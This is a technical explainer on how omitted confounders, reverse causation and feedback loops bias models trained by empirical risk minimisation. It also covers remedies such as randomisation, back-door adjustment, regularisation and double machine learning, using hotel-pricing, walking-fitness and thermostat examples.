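# Omitted confounders and reverse causation as sources of bias in models trained by empirical risk minimisation

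## Prediction, intervention and what empirical risk minimisation optimises

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train a predictive model, selects the candidate model with the lowest average error on a set of collected examples. The selected model captures which outcomes accompany which inputs, but people often want to know what would happen if they changed the inputs themselves. The association between an input and an outcome can differ from the effect of changing the input when an unrecorded variable affects both, when the outcome affects the input, or when each affects the other. Economists worked on this problem long before machine learning researchers did.

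Microsoft Research gives the example of a hotel that keeps weekly records of its room price and demand. When an event such as a trade fair comes to town, the manager raises the price, and guests come anyway because they are attending the event. The records do not include these events, so a model trained only on price and demand will associate high prices with high demand. If the hotel uses the model to choose a price, the hotel will end up with a very high one.

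Real hotels show the same pattern. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, uses about 60,000 bookings from nine European hotels over some 14 months. The paper notes that managers raise prices in busy periods, so price and sales rise together. Earlier studies had documented this correlation widely in the industry. If it were read as causal, it would imply that raising prices increases demand.

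Suppose the laundry that washes the hotel's sheets sees a price of €200 posted for Saturday and wants to predict how many rooms will fill. A high price is good evidence of a busy night, whatever the reason for the price, so the model's prediction is the right one to use. A manager deciding whether to charge €200 on a quiet Saturday in February has a different problem, because charging that price will not cause a fair to take place. She needs to know how the price itself would affect demand if the date and local events stayed the same.

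Questions like the laundry's are old and need no theory of causes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with Edmond Halley, who in 1693 turned the birth and death records of Breslau into a table of survival by age and used it to work out what a life annuity should cost. The table was enough for this purpose, on the assumption that selling someone an annuity did not change how long they lived. It would have been little use for working out whether moving to Breslau would lengthen a Londoner's life.

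### What the training procedure converges to

Write X for the input, Y for the outcome and h for a candidate predictor. Given n recorded pairs, ERM picks, from whatever family of predictors the designer allows, the h that minimises

(1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ, h(xᵢ)).

This average stands in for a quantity that nobody can compute, the expected loss on a fresh pair from the same source. That expected loss is the statistical risk. With squared loss it is

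R_stat(h) = E[(Y − h(X))²].

To see which h makes it smallest, fix one value x and suppose the model predicts the number c there. The expected squared error splits in two:

E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)².

Only the last term involves c, and it vanishes when c equals the average outcome among the cases with X = x. So the best predictor under squared loss is the conditional mean, E[Y | X = x], and with enough data and a flexible enough family ERM converges to it. (Other losses have other targets. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, leads to conditional probabilities, and everything below applies to them with small changes.)

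Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, stresses that this approach assumes only that the observations are independent and that X and Y have the same joint distribution in the test data as in the training data. These assumptions are acceptable for the laundry. But a manager who starts setting prices by a new rule deliberately changes the joint distribution, so the second assumption no longer holds.

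### Setting a variable instead of observing it

Ordinary probability notation has no symbol for the manager's question. Conditioning on X = x always means picking out the cases in which X happened to be x. The usual remedy is a structural causal model, a list of equations with one line for each variable, where each line describes how the world produces that variable from its causes. For the hotel:

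Event = U₁
Price = g(Event, U₂)
Demand = f(Price) + k(Event) + U₃

The U's are independent influences from outside the model, such as the manager's whims or the weather. The equals signs work like assignments in a computer program, and Hardt and Recht present such models as programs that generate data step by step. The program first determines whether there is a fair, then the manager computes a price, and then the guests respond. One could solve the third equation for Price, but the result would not describe how the manager sets the price.

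A causal graph is the same model without the formulas. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, here Event → Price, Event → Demand and Price → Demand.

An intervention overwrites one line of the program. To find out what a price of €200 would do, we replace the second line with Price = 200, leave the others alone and run the program again. We write this as do(Price = 200), and on the graph it deletes the arrow from Event to Price. In the altered program, fairs still come to town and bring guests, but they no longer affect the price.

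Now gather everything in the demand line other than f into a single residual ξ, so that Y = f(X) + ξ, and shift any constant into f so that ξ averages zero. The two questions then have these answers:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = f(x)
E[Y | X = x] = f(x) + E[ξ | X = x]

The causal function f describes how Y responds when someone sets X. Under this intervention, the residual ξ is unrelated to the chosen price and averages out. In the records, expensive nights tend to be fair nights, so ξ tends to be positive when the price is high, and the model attributes the fair's guests to the price. The extra term E[ξ | X = x] is the bias, and its size depends on how strongly the fair affects price and demand.

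There is a risk to match the manager's question as well. The causal risk of a predictor is its expected loss when someone sets the inputs independently of their usual causes. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, define the two risks side by side, and they draw the interventional inputs from the same overall distribution as the recorded ones. For the hotel this amounts to keeping the same collection of prices but dealing them out to weeks at random. Any difference between the risks then comes from how demand goes with price, since the prices themselves are equally common in both. Under squared loss,

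R_stat(h) = E[(h(X) − E[Y | X])²] + E[Var(Y | X)]
R_causal(h) = E[(h(X) − f(X))²] + Var(ξ)

The conditional mean minimises the statistical risk and f minimises the causal risk. ERM works on the statistical one.

Setting h = f in the formula for statistical risk gives Var(ξ), which exceeds the minimum whenever the average residual varies with X. On held-out records drawn from the same distribution as the training data, the function the manager needs will then have a higher expected error than the one that would mislead her. Cross-validation selects models by their error on such records, so it will tend to reject f even if f is among the candidates. Athey reports that a predictive regression often explains much of the variation in outcomes where the causal model explains very little, and that economists typically accept the loss of accuracy to get an unbiased estimate of the effect.

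### Common causes, reverse causes and feedback

A confounder is a common cause of the input and the outcome. It is hidden, or omitted, if the model does not receive it. In *Machine Learning*, Cho (2025) gives an example from driving. Someone who knew cars only from dashboard data would see that the turn indicator and the steering wheel move together, and might conclude that one controls the other. In fact, the driver's intention to turn causes both movements. The indicator has no effect on the wheel, whereas in the hotel example the price does have an effect, which the confounder hides. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes hidden confounders as a central limitation on causal reasoning about complex biological systems.

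In reverse causation the outcome causes the input. A model can predict the temperature of a room well from a thermometer reading, but warming the bulb with a thumb does not heat the room. Here f is flat, and the model's accuracy comes entirely from the effect of the room's temperature on the reading.

Simultaneity means that the input and the outcome influence each other. For example, a bad mood in either of two flatmates may worsen the other's mood. Regressing one flatmate's mood on the other's mixes the two effects, so the coefficient generally measures neither.

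Economists call all of these endogeneity, meaning that the input depends statistically on the residual ξ. For example, years of schooling and earnings can be linked in several ways. Rich parents can pay for a longer education and also help their children get good jobs, and people who already earn well can afford to go back for another degree. A researcher may be sure that schooling is endogenous in an equation for earnings without knowing how much each route contributes.

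The meaning of "confounding" varies between fields. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, use it for all of these cases, for simplicity, and point out that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses it just as broadly. Below, it refers only to common causes, because the other cases need different remedies. Adding a column that records the fairs could repair the hotel's data, but no extra column can make a thermometer's reading a cause of the room's temperature.

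In 1914 Henry Moore reported that the price of pig iron rose with output and called this a law of demand. Philip Wright objected in a review that producers who multiplied their output in the hope of higher prices would be disappointed. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2025) traces the method of instruments to an appendix in Wright's 1928 book on tariffs, where he used outside influences on supply, such as the weather, to isolate the response of demand to price. Trygve Haavelmo made the general point in 1943 with the equations y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂. He showed that ax is not the expected value of y given x. The coefficient a is instead defined by an experiment in which, say, a government controls x. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) traces the do-operator to Haavelmo's procedure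 of changing one equation and keeping the rest.

Haavelmo's pair of equations contains a loop, whereas the standard causal graph has none. Heckman and Pinto (2013) argue in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* that such graphs therefore cannot, in general, handle simultaneous causes. For Wright's market, at least, Abbring and colleagues remove the loop by treating the entire demand curve and the entire supply curve as nodes that jointly determine price and quantity. This requires an account of how the market settles on a price, which economics provides. It is less obvious what the equivalent account would be for the flatmates.

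### Why more records of the same kind do not help

Overfitting and sampling error, which are better known, can also make a model wrong. A model overfits when its family of predictors is too rich for the sample, so that it fits chance patterns in the training data. Even a simple model has sampling error, because another sample of the same size would have given a somewhat different fit.

Both shrink as data accumulate. For one fixed model with a loss between 0 and 1, Cho shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the statistical risk exceeds the average loss on n examples by less than √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). At 95% confidence, that margin is about 0.043 for 1,000 examples and 0.0043 for 100,000. Choosing the model from a large set of candidates widens the margin, but for a finite set it still goes to zero as n grows.

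The guarantee, though, bounds only the distance to the statistical risk. A hotel with ten million records gets an excellent estimate of E[Y | X], but that expectation still includes the term E[ξ | X]. In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) draws a parallel between generalising from a sample to its population, where overfitting causes error, and generalising from the observed population to the same population under intervention, where confounding causes error. He argues that limiting a model's complexity, the standard protection against overfitting, can also help against confounding, subject to conditions on the confounder. Even so, collecting more of the same data helps only with generalising from the sample to the population.

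In economics, identification is the question of whether an effect could be worked out even with infinite data. Athey judges that machine learning adds little to that question, despite its strength in fitting flexible functions. Two imaginary hotels show why. The first has no fairs, and its guests take a high price as a sign of quality, so raising the price increases sales. At the second, guests dislike high prices, but fairs push up both price and demand. Prices and sales can have exactly the same joint distribution at both hotels, even though raising the price in an ordinary week would increase sales at the first and reduce them at the second.

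Vankadara and colleagues make the same point about their linear model, whose observational distribution is identical to that of an ordinary regression with no confounder. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) states the point generally: where identification fails, two causal models can satisfy the same assumptions and have the same observational distribution, yet imply different effects. An owner can tell which of the two hotels she has only by experimenting with the price or finding out how the recorded prices were set.

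## How omitted common causes, reverse causation and feedback bias the fit

If Y = f(X) + ξ, ERM learns f(x) + E[ξ | X = x] instead of f(x). Akbar and colleagues call the difference confounding bias and treat it as a property of the data. They distinguish it from statistical bias, which arises when the family of predictors is too narrow to fit E[Y | X] and which a larger family can remove. The size and sign of confounding bias depend on why ξ varies with X.

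### A common cause missing from the data

Suppose all the effects are straight lines, so that Y = bX + cC + M. Here C is a hidden confounder, M is noise unrelated to X and C, and every variable has mean zero. Least squares, which is ERM with squared loss and a straight-line predictor, picks the slope Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Putting the equation for Y into that expression gives

learned slope = b + c · Cov(X, C)/Var(X).

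The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It is the product of c, the effect of the confounder on the outcome, and Cov(X, C)/Var(X), the slope from regressing C on X. The bias arises because X acts as a proxy for the missing C, and it disappears if either factor is zero. It is positive when C pushes X and Y in the same direction and negative when it pushes them in opposite directions, so people who know the subject can often guess its sign without measuring C. In the hotel example, fairs raise both price and demand, which biases the slope upwards.

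A small example makes the sizes concrete:

X = C + N
Y = X + 2C + M

C, N and M are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, X could be how much a person walks, Y their score on a fitness test, and C their underlying health, which makes them walk more and makes them fitter. N covers the other reasons for walking. Making someone walk one unit more raises their score by 1.

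Walking (X) has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with health (C), so each extra unit of walking goes with half a unit of extra health. Each unit of health adds 2 points. The bias is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, and ERM learns a slope of 2 instead of the true 1.

Y = 3C + N + M has variance 11, and its covariance with X is 4. A predictor with slope s therefore has statistical risk 11 − 8s + 2s², which is 3 for the learned slope and 5 for the causal one. For the causal risk, X is drawn separately, with variance 2 and no link to C. The residual 2C + M has variance 5, so the risk is 2(s − 1)² + 5, which is 7 for the learned slope and 5 for the causal one. (Vankadara and colleagues prove the corresponding formulas for any number of inputs.) A slope of 0 also has a causal risk of 7, so for predicting what happens when people change how much they walk, the fitted model is only as accurate as one that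 ignores walking.

A neural network would do no better here, because the conditional mean is the straight line 2X. In other cases, a flexible model learns a bias with a more complicated shape. If the confounder is a trade fair that either takes place or doesn't, the bias at each price is, up to a constant, the number of extra guests a fair brings times the probability of a fair given that price. If this probability rises with price in an S-curve, as it might, the model would learn a curved response to price even if the real response were a straight line.

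Extra inputs can improve the predictions while making the bias worse. Suppose living farther from a station makes people walk more, and this distance, W, is independent of everything else and has variance 1. Now X = W + C + N, and Y is as before. A model that receives only X learns a slope of 1.67. A model that also receives W can subtract it from X, leaving C + N, which predicts health better than X does. The best prediction becomes 2X − W, and the statistical risk falls from 3.67 to 3. But the slope on walking is now further from the true effect. The model also gives distance a slope of −1, although distance is unrelated to health and affects fitness only through walking.

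### When the outcome causes the input

Now let Y be the severity of an infection, with variance 1, and let X be the patient's fever, equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. Cooling the patient doesn't change the infection, so f is zero and the residual is Y itself. The covariance of X and Y is 1 and the variance of X is 2, so ERM fits a slope of ½, which is entirely bias.

This is harmless for diagnosis. A doctor who sees a high temperature wants to estimate how severe the infection is, and ½X is the best available estimate, with a statistical risk of 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal function. The same slope is misleading for treatment, because it implies that an ice bath that lowers the fever by two units will lower the infection's severity by one. The causal risk of ½X is 1.5, compared with 1 for a model that predicts no effect.

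Many models take both causes and effects of the outcome as inputs, and the effects distort the slopes of the causes. Suppose severity is Y = A + M, where A is the patient's exposure to the virus, and the fever X is again Y plus noise, with A, M and the noise independent and each of variance 1. Raising exposure by one unit raises severity by one unit, and a model trained on exposure alone learns this slope. Adding the fever as an input changes the best prediction to (A + X)/2. The slope on exposure falls to one half because part of exposure's effect now enters the prediction through the fever.

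Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call prediction from cause to effect causal and prediction from effect to cause anticausal. They point out that anticausal prediction is everywhere in machine learning, though it may sound unnatural. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits infers a cause from its effect, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) likewise notes that many classifiers turned out to solve anticausal problems. Anticausal prediction does no harm in digit recognition, since nobody edits the image in the hope of changing the writer's intention.

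*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* assumes that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how common each value of the cause is. If so, a change in how common those values are need not alter the rule from cause to effect, but it generally alters the rule from effect back to cause. For example, if a second hospital has the same thermometers but a wider mix of patients, so that severity has variance 4, the best slope for diagnosis there is 4/5 instead of 1/2. The paper therefore recommends modelling how the cause produces the effect, then applying Bayes' rule with the new frequencies of the cause. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that one should expect a conditional distribution to stay fixed only in the causal direction.

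The assumption also yields a prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which the designer adds many unlabelled inputs to a small labelled set. Unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of how X is distributed. When X is the cause, that distribution should carry no information about how Y responds to X, so the extra inputs should be useless. When X is the effect, they may help. Images of handwritten digits, for example, may form clusters because each writer meant to write one of ten digits. In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues compared this prediction with performance figures from three earlier studies and found support for it. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* mentions similar results for language tasks. The 2012 comparison is fairly light evidence because it reused published benchmarks instead of running new experiments, but it suggests that causal direction affects ordinary prediction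 too.

### Feedback

A thermostat makes a good example of feedback because everyone knows which way the effects go. Let X be how hard a radiator runs and Y the temperature of the room, both measured from their usual levels:

X = aY + N
Y = bX + M

The radiator warms the room, so b is positive. The thermostat turns the radiator down when the room is warm, so a is negative. N stands for people fiddling with the dial and M for the weather, and the two are independent. Substituting each equation into the other gives

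X = (N + aM)/(1 − ab)
Y = (bN + M)/(1 − ab)

and dividing the covariance of X and Y by the variance of X gives

learned slope = (b·Var(N) + a·Var(M)) / (Var(N) + a²·Var(M)).

If b = 0.5, a = −1 and the variances are 1, the learned slope is (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25. A model trained on this house's records therefore predicts that turning up the radiator will cool the room.

The sign is wrong because the weather affects the radiator through the thermostat. In a cold spell M is low and the radiator runs hard, so X and M have a negative covariance, a·Var(M)/(1 − ab) = −0.67. Dividing that by the variance of X, 0.89, gives a bias of −0.75. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) works through the same pair of equations. Akbar and colleagues derive the same kind of bias for a market in which price and demand affect each other. As in the fever example, the learned slope has a statistical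 risk of 0.5 and a causal risk of 1.5, while the causal slope has a statistical and causal risk of 1.

The learned slope depends on which source of variation dominates. If the weather never changed and only the dial did, the slope would be b. If only the weather changed, the slope would be 1/a, which is the thermostat's equation inverted. Similarly, price rose with output in Henry Moore's law of demand for pig iron, probably because demand shifted much more than supply and his figures traced something close to a supply curve. When a and b have the same sign, the loop exaggerates the effect. If each of two flatmates picks up half of the other's mood, regressing one mood on the other gives a slope of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

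### Equilibrium, and what an intervention does to a loop

The algebra treats radiator and room as if they determined each other instantly. This is usually justified by assuming that each record shows a system that has settled. If N is fixed at 1 and M at 0, and radiator and room both start at zero and respond in turn, the radiator first goes to 1 and the room to 0.5. The thermostat then cuts the radiator to 0.5 and the room falls to 0.25, the radiator rises to 0.75, and so on. The values converge to 2/3 and 1/3, the solution of the equations. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by ab, so this process converges when ab lies between −1 and 1.

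The condition for a unique solution is weaker. Ni shows that one exists whenever ab is not 1. With a = −2 and b = 1, the equations have one solution, but a system that responds in full steps overshoots it by more each time. If both variables instead adjust gradually and continuously, they converge to it. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) gives a similar example from a power grid, where the equilibrium is well defined although the step-by-step process diverges. At a = b = 1, the equations have infinitely many solutions if N + M is zero and none otherwise.

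Ni points out that the variables generally have a different covariance if new, independent shocks arrive at every step instead of staying constant while the system settles. If the radiator setting and room temperature each respond to the other's previous value, such shocks make their covariance at the same moment zero. A model trained on simultaneous readings would then learn a slope of 0 from the same a and b that gave −0.25 before. A model that predicts the next temperature from the present radiator setting would learn 0.5, the correct effect.

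Causal loops might appear only because measurement is slow. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, takes roughly this view of physical systems in which influence takes time to travel. In such systems, a loop among variables at one instant is an artefact of leaving out time, and including time turns the loop into an ordinary chain of causes. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, had argued that a variable need not be a measurement at a particular instant. A causal graph can also describe how holding some variables fixed shifts the equilibrium of the others, and a loop in such a graph makes sense. Kalinin accepts these models as descriptions of equilibrium, so the two papers disagree less than they appear to. The difference hardly matters to someone with monthly averages, because the thermostat has acted many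 times within each row.

Some feedback loops never settle. In the standard model of rabbits and wolves, which Mooij and colleagues use as an example, the two populations cycle indefinitely. Keeping the number of wolves fixed at a high enough level ends the cycle, and the rabbits die out.

An intervention on a loop replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If someone disconnects the thermostat and locks the radiator at x, that setting replaces the first equation, and Y = bx + M remains. One more unit of heating then has an effect of b = 0.5, regardless of how the thermostat behaved before. If the thermostat stays connected, turning the dial up by one unit raises the radiator by only 0.67 and the room by 0.33, because the thermostat counteracts part of the change.

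With more than two variables, fixing one can leave the rest without any equilibrium. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give a general theory of cyclic models and warn that a model with a unique solution may lose it under an intervention. Suppose Y and Z each pass on the whole of the other's value, while X acts as a brake:

Y = Z + X + N
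Z = Y + M
X = −Y + L

These equations have exactly one solution, in which Y = L + M + N. But if X is held at some value x, the first two equations can both be true only if x + M + N = 0, which will almost never be the case. X can then no longer stabilise Y and Z, so they grow without bound in magnitude.

The effect of setting a variable can also depend on how it is set. In *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, Mooij (2026) studies a bath with the tap running and the drain open. At equilibrium the outflow equals the inflow, the outflow depends on the size of the drain and the water pressure, and the pressure depends on the depth. If someone keeps the water 30 cm deep by adding and removing water with a bucket, the outflow through the drain depends on the depth they chose. If they adjust the size of the drain instead, the outflow still equals the inflow from the tap at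 any depth. So do(depth = 30 cm) has no single effect on the outflow. Mooij proposes a notation that specifies which equation the intervention replaces, along with the variable and its value. For a system at equilibrium, even a perfect estimate of "the effect of X" may be ambiguous unless it specifies how X is changed.

### Why the data cannot reveal the error

In the walking and fitness example, the errors of the learned line are Y − 2X = C − N + M. Their covariance with X is 1 − 1 = 0, and because all the variables are normal, this means the errors are independent of X. A plot of the errors against walking will therefore show no pattern. The accuracy of the fit doesn't reveal the bias either. Kalinin observes that one can swap the target and an input of a predictive model without any statistical penalty. Here, walking and fitness each explain 73% of the variance in the other.

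The problem goes deeper than diagnostic plots. Means, variances and covariances completely determine a joint normal distribution, so any linear normal model in which X has variance 2, Y has variance 11 and their covariance is 4 will fit the data exactly as well as the true one. Several very different models do:

- Nothing confounds the two, and Y = 2X + M′ with M′ of variance 3. The variance of Y is 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 and the covariance is 2 × 2 = 4. Walking has an effect of 2.
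- Fitness causes walking, with X = (4/11)Y plus noise of variance 6/11. Making people walk more has no effect.
- X = C + N as before, but Y = 3X − 2C + M. Perhaps C now measures how close people are to retirement, and older people walk more but are less fit. Walking has an effect of 3.

The effect can also lie outside this range. If C has variance 2 and is the only cause of X, so that X = C, then Y = bX + (2 − b)C + M′ fits for every value of b. Vankadara and colleagues use a model of this type, in which the inputs are an exact function of the hidden variables.

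Feedback loops increase the number of models that can fit the same data. The radiator model has four unknowns (a, b and two variances), but normally distributed data give only three numbers from which to calculate them. Its records fit equally well with a house that has no thermostat and a radiator that cools the room by 0.25 per unit. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove a similar result for larger systems: for certain groups of interacting variables with normal noise, covariances alone cannot determine the effects within the group, so further information is needed, such as targeted experiments.

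Data that are not normally distributed can reveal more. If C and N in the walking example are instead fair coin flips worth +1 or −1, the variances are unchanged and the learned slope is still 2. When X is 2 or −2, the coins agree, so C − N is zero and the errors have variance 1. When X is 0, the coins disagree and the errors have variance 5. This pattern rules out a straight line with constant, independent noise. It does not prove there is a confounder, because an unconfounded model with noisier outcomes at X = 0 would produce the same data.

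A family of methods uses such patterns to infer causal direction. The best known, LiNGAM, assumes linear effects, independent non-normal noise, and no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, as Ni explains, regressing in the causal direction leaves errors that are independent of the input, while regressing in the reverse direction leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the input but not independent of it. This difference identifies the cause. Hidden confounders break the basic argument, though extensions of it can still recover some relations. Without any restriction on the functions and the noise, every joint distribution of two variables fits a model in either direction. The extra information therefore comes from assumptions about the mechanism, which the same data can only partly check.

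### What regularisation can and cannot do

In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing describes how regularisation can help against confounding. Confounding often inflates coefficients, and regularisation penalises large ones, so this help can remain even with unlimited data, when there is no overfitting to prevent.

Ridge regression, a common form, adds λ times the squared slope to the average loss. In the walking example the learned slope becomes 4/(2 + λ). A penalty of 2 therefore brings it down to exactly 1, the true effect. But other models fit the same data, and each requires a different penalty:

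| How the data arise | Effect of setting X | Penalty that recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Y = X + 2C + M, with C hidden | 1 | 2 |
| Y = 2X + M′, no confounder | 2 | 0 |
| Y = 3X − 2C + M, with C hidden | 3 | −2/3 |
| Y causes X | 0 | infinite |

In the third row the confounder hides part of the effect, so any positive penalty increases the error. The records don't show which row applies. Cross-validation, the standard way of choosing λ, minimises statistical risk, so with unlimited data it would set λ to zero in all four cases. Janzing calls cross-validation pointless for this purpose.

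With many inputs, the case for a penalty is somewhat stronger. Vankadara and colleagues split the vector of learned coefficients into a causal part and a confounding part, and define the confounding strength ζ as the share of the learned vector's squared length that comes from the confounding part. In the walking example both parts equal 1 and ζ is ½. They focus on the case where the two parts point in unrelated directions, as one might expect if the causal mechanism and the confounding are unrelated. In many dimensions, two such vectors are almost perpendicular, so their sum is longer than the causal part alone and shrinking it helps. They prove that the best penalty for causal purposes is then heavier than the best one for prediction, as Janzing had conjectured, and that it grows with ζ. If ζ is 1 or more, the best causal penalty is infinite, which means discarding the data. If ζ is negative,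 as in the third row of the table, the best causal penalty is lighter than the best one for prediction and can be negative.

With unlimited data and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the best penalty is ζ/(1 − ζ). It shortens the learned vector without changing its direction, so the vector still points partly in the direction of the confounding. When the causal and confounding parts are perpendicular, it follows from their formulas that the best penalty leaves a fraction 1 − ζ of the excess causal risk, which is half when ζ = ½. Full recovery was possible in the walking example only because the model had a single slope, so only its size needed correcting.

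Using any of this requires knowing ζ. Janzing estimates it from the data with an earlier method and reports reasonable results on some simulated and real data. Vankadara and colleagues note that the method relies on a linear model, many inputs and unrelated mechanisms. Akbar and colleagues later tried Janzing's penalties on 12 datasets from an optical device with a known causal function, scoring each method from 0 for that function to 1 for the worst possible error. Plain least squares scored 0.827 on average, his version of ridge 0.823 and his version of the lasso, which penalises absolute values instead of squares, 0.821. With standard errors of about 0.08, these differences are negligible. The device's images have only nine pixels, which may be too few for an argument about random directions in high dimensions to apply.

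## Recovering the causal effect with adjustment, instruments and proxies

Researchers cannot tell from records of walking and fitness alone how much of the learned slope is due to confounding. They can find out from an experiment, a record of the confounder, or other variables whose place in the causal graph they already know.

### Randomising the input

Suppose researchers decide by lottery how much each person walks, and everyone complies. The lottery replaces the equation X = C + N, so health no longer affects walking. If the assigned amounts have the same variance as before, 2, then the covariance of X with Y = X + 2C + M is also 2, and least squares gives a slope of 1. The training procedure is the same, but the data now come from the distribution under intervention, so the statistical risk equals the causal risk and ERM minimises both.

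Randomising also removes the other two sources of bias. If a lottery decides how much to warm or cool each patient, so that the infection no longer influences body temperature, the slope of severity on temperature falls from 0.5 to 0, the true effect. If someone disconnects the thermostat and sets the radiator by rolling dice, the slope goes from −0.25 to 0.5. Randomising deletes every arrow into X, including any that nobody had thought of.

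In a particular sample, the healthier people can still end up with longer walks by chance. With 1,000 people, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.05.

Trials are often expensive or unethical, and people do not always comply. If people who drew long walks stay at home when they feel ill, the amount they actually walk depends on their health again, and regressing fitness on it brings back the bias. The draw is still random, however, and the method of instruments uses that randomness.

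### Adjusting for recorded confounders

If the records include health, researchers can compare people of equal health who walk different amounts, then average the comparisons over the population. This is the back-door formula:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ P(c) · E[Y | X = x, C = c]

The sum runs over the values c of the confounder and becomes an integral if the confounder is continuous. The ordinary conditional mean is the same sum with P(c | x) in place of P(c). *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* points out that observing and intervening differ only in these weights. The weights are equal when a lottery assigns x. In the walking example, E[Y | X = x, C = c] is x + 2c, where c is health. Average health in the whole population is 0, so the back-door formula gives x. Average health among people who walk an amount x is x/2, so the conditional mean is 2x.

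A back-door path is any path between X and Y in the causal graph that begins with an arrow into X. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* lists two conditions for a set of covariates. The set must block every back-door path, and it must contain no effect of X. It does not have to include the confounder itself. If poor health reduced walking only through a doctor's advice to rest, a record of the advice would be enough.

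Adjustment also requires cases with the same covariates but different treatments. In the variant where health was the only cause of walking, so that X = C, people of equal health all walk the same amount, and the formula includes averages over cases that do not exist. Some researchers weight each case by the inverse of the probability of its treatment given the covariates, which targets the same quantity. The missing cases then have a probability of zero, which would be the denominator of their weights.

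### Double machine learning

With one covariate and straight-line effects, adding health to the regression gives a slope of 1 on walking. With hundreds of covariates, or covariates in the form of text or images, nobody knows what shape the adjustment should take. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, describe a method that leaves the shape to a flexible learner. In its simplest form it assumes that Y is θX plus an unknown function of the covariates plus noise, and it estimates θ as follows:

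1. Split the data into several parts. For each part, train one model on the other parts to predict Y from the covariates, and another to predict X from them.
2. Subtract the predictions from the actual values, leaving a residual for Y and a residual for X.
3. Regress the residuals of Y on the residuals of X. The slope is the estimate of θ.

In the walking example, the best prediction of fitness from health is 3C, which leaves a residual of N + M. The best prediction of walking from health is C, which leaves a residual of N. Regressing N + M on N gives a coefficient of 1.

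Predicting X as well as Y makes the estimated effect less sensitive to errors in either model. Suppose both models shrink their coefficients by 10%, as regularised models tend to, and predict 2.7C and 0.9C. The residuals are then N + M + 0.3C and N + 0.1C, and the slope is 1.03/1.01, or about 1.02. A more obvious method is to estimate health's direct contribution to fitness, 2C, subtract it and regress the rest on walking. If that estimate is also 10% too low, the slope is 1.1. In double machine learning, the errors affect the estimate only as products of two small numbers, a property that Ahrens and colleagues call Neyman orthogonality.

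Splitting the sample deals with overfitting. A model that has memorised its training cases predicts them almost perfectly, so the residuals on those cases are too small and no longer independent of the noise. Predictions for cases outside the training set do not have this problem.

The two models still have to be reasonably accurate, and it can be hard to tell whether they are. Ahrens and colleagues revisit a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job in an online labour market, with covariates that include the text of the job description. The estimated effect varied enough between learners that all seemed reasonable to change the economic conclusion. They also stress that no estimation method can replace the identifying assumptions. If nobody recorded health, the double machine learning estimate on the walking data converges to 2 with any learner.

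### Controls that add bias

Adjusting for every variable in the records can make a causal estimate worse. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) goes through a series of causal graphs in which adjusting for one more covariate helps, makes no difference or does harm.

Adjusting for a common effect of the treatment and the outcome can bias an estimate that was correct without it. Suppose that in the trial where a lottery sets how much people walk, the researchers also record how keen each person has become on hiking, K = X + Y + E, with E independent noise of variance 1. Regressing fitness on walking alone gives the correct slope of 1. Adding K changes the best prediction to (5/6)K − (2/3)X, so walking now appears to make people less fit. This happens because, among people who are equally keen on hiking, the other causes of fitness tend to be weaker in those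 who walk more. Yet adding K reduces the statistical risk from 5 to 0.83, so any procedure that selects inputs by predictive accuracy will include it.

Cinelli and colleagues suggest that this explains an old puzzle in epidemiology. Babies of smokers are more likely to die than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the reverse is true. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do malnutrition and birth defects. If an underweight baby's mother does not smoke, the low weight must have another cause, which may well be more dangerous.

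Adjusting for a covariate that precedes the treatment can also introduce bias. Suppose researchers want to know whether one person's civic engagement encourages another's, and they study only pairs of friends. If altruistic people are more likely to become friends, friendship is a common effect of both people's characters. Studying only friends then creates an association between two characters that were unrelated in the population, and each character also affects that person's engagement. If friendship also directly affects the second person's engagement, the estimate is biased whether or not the researchers restrict the study to friends.

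Three other kinds of variable are also bad controls. Adjusting for lung capacity would remove any part of walking's effect that works through the lungs. Adjusting for an effect of the outcome distorts the slope, as adding fever to the model of exposure and infection did, though the slope would still correctly be zero if exposure had no effect. Adjusting for a cause of X that affects Y only through X amplifies any remaining confounding, as adjusting for distance to the station did earlier.

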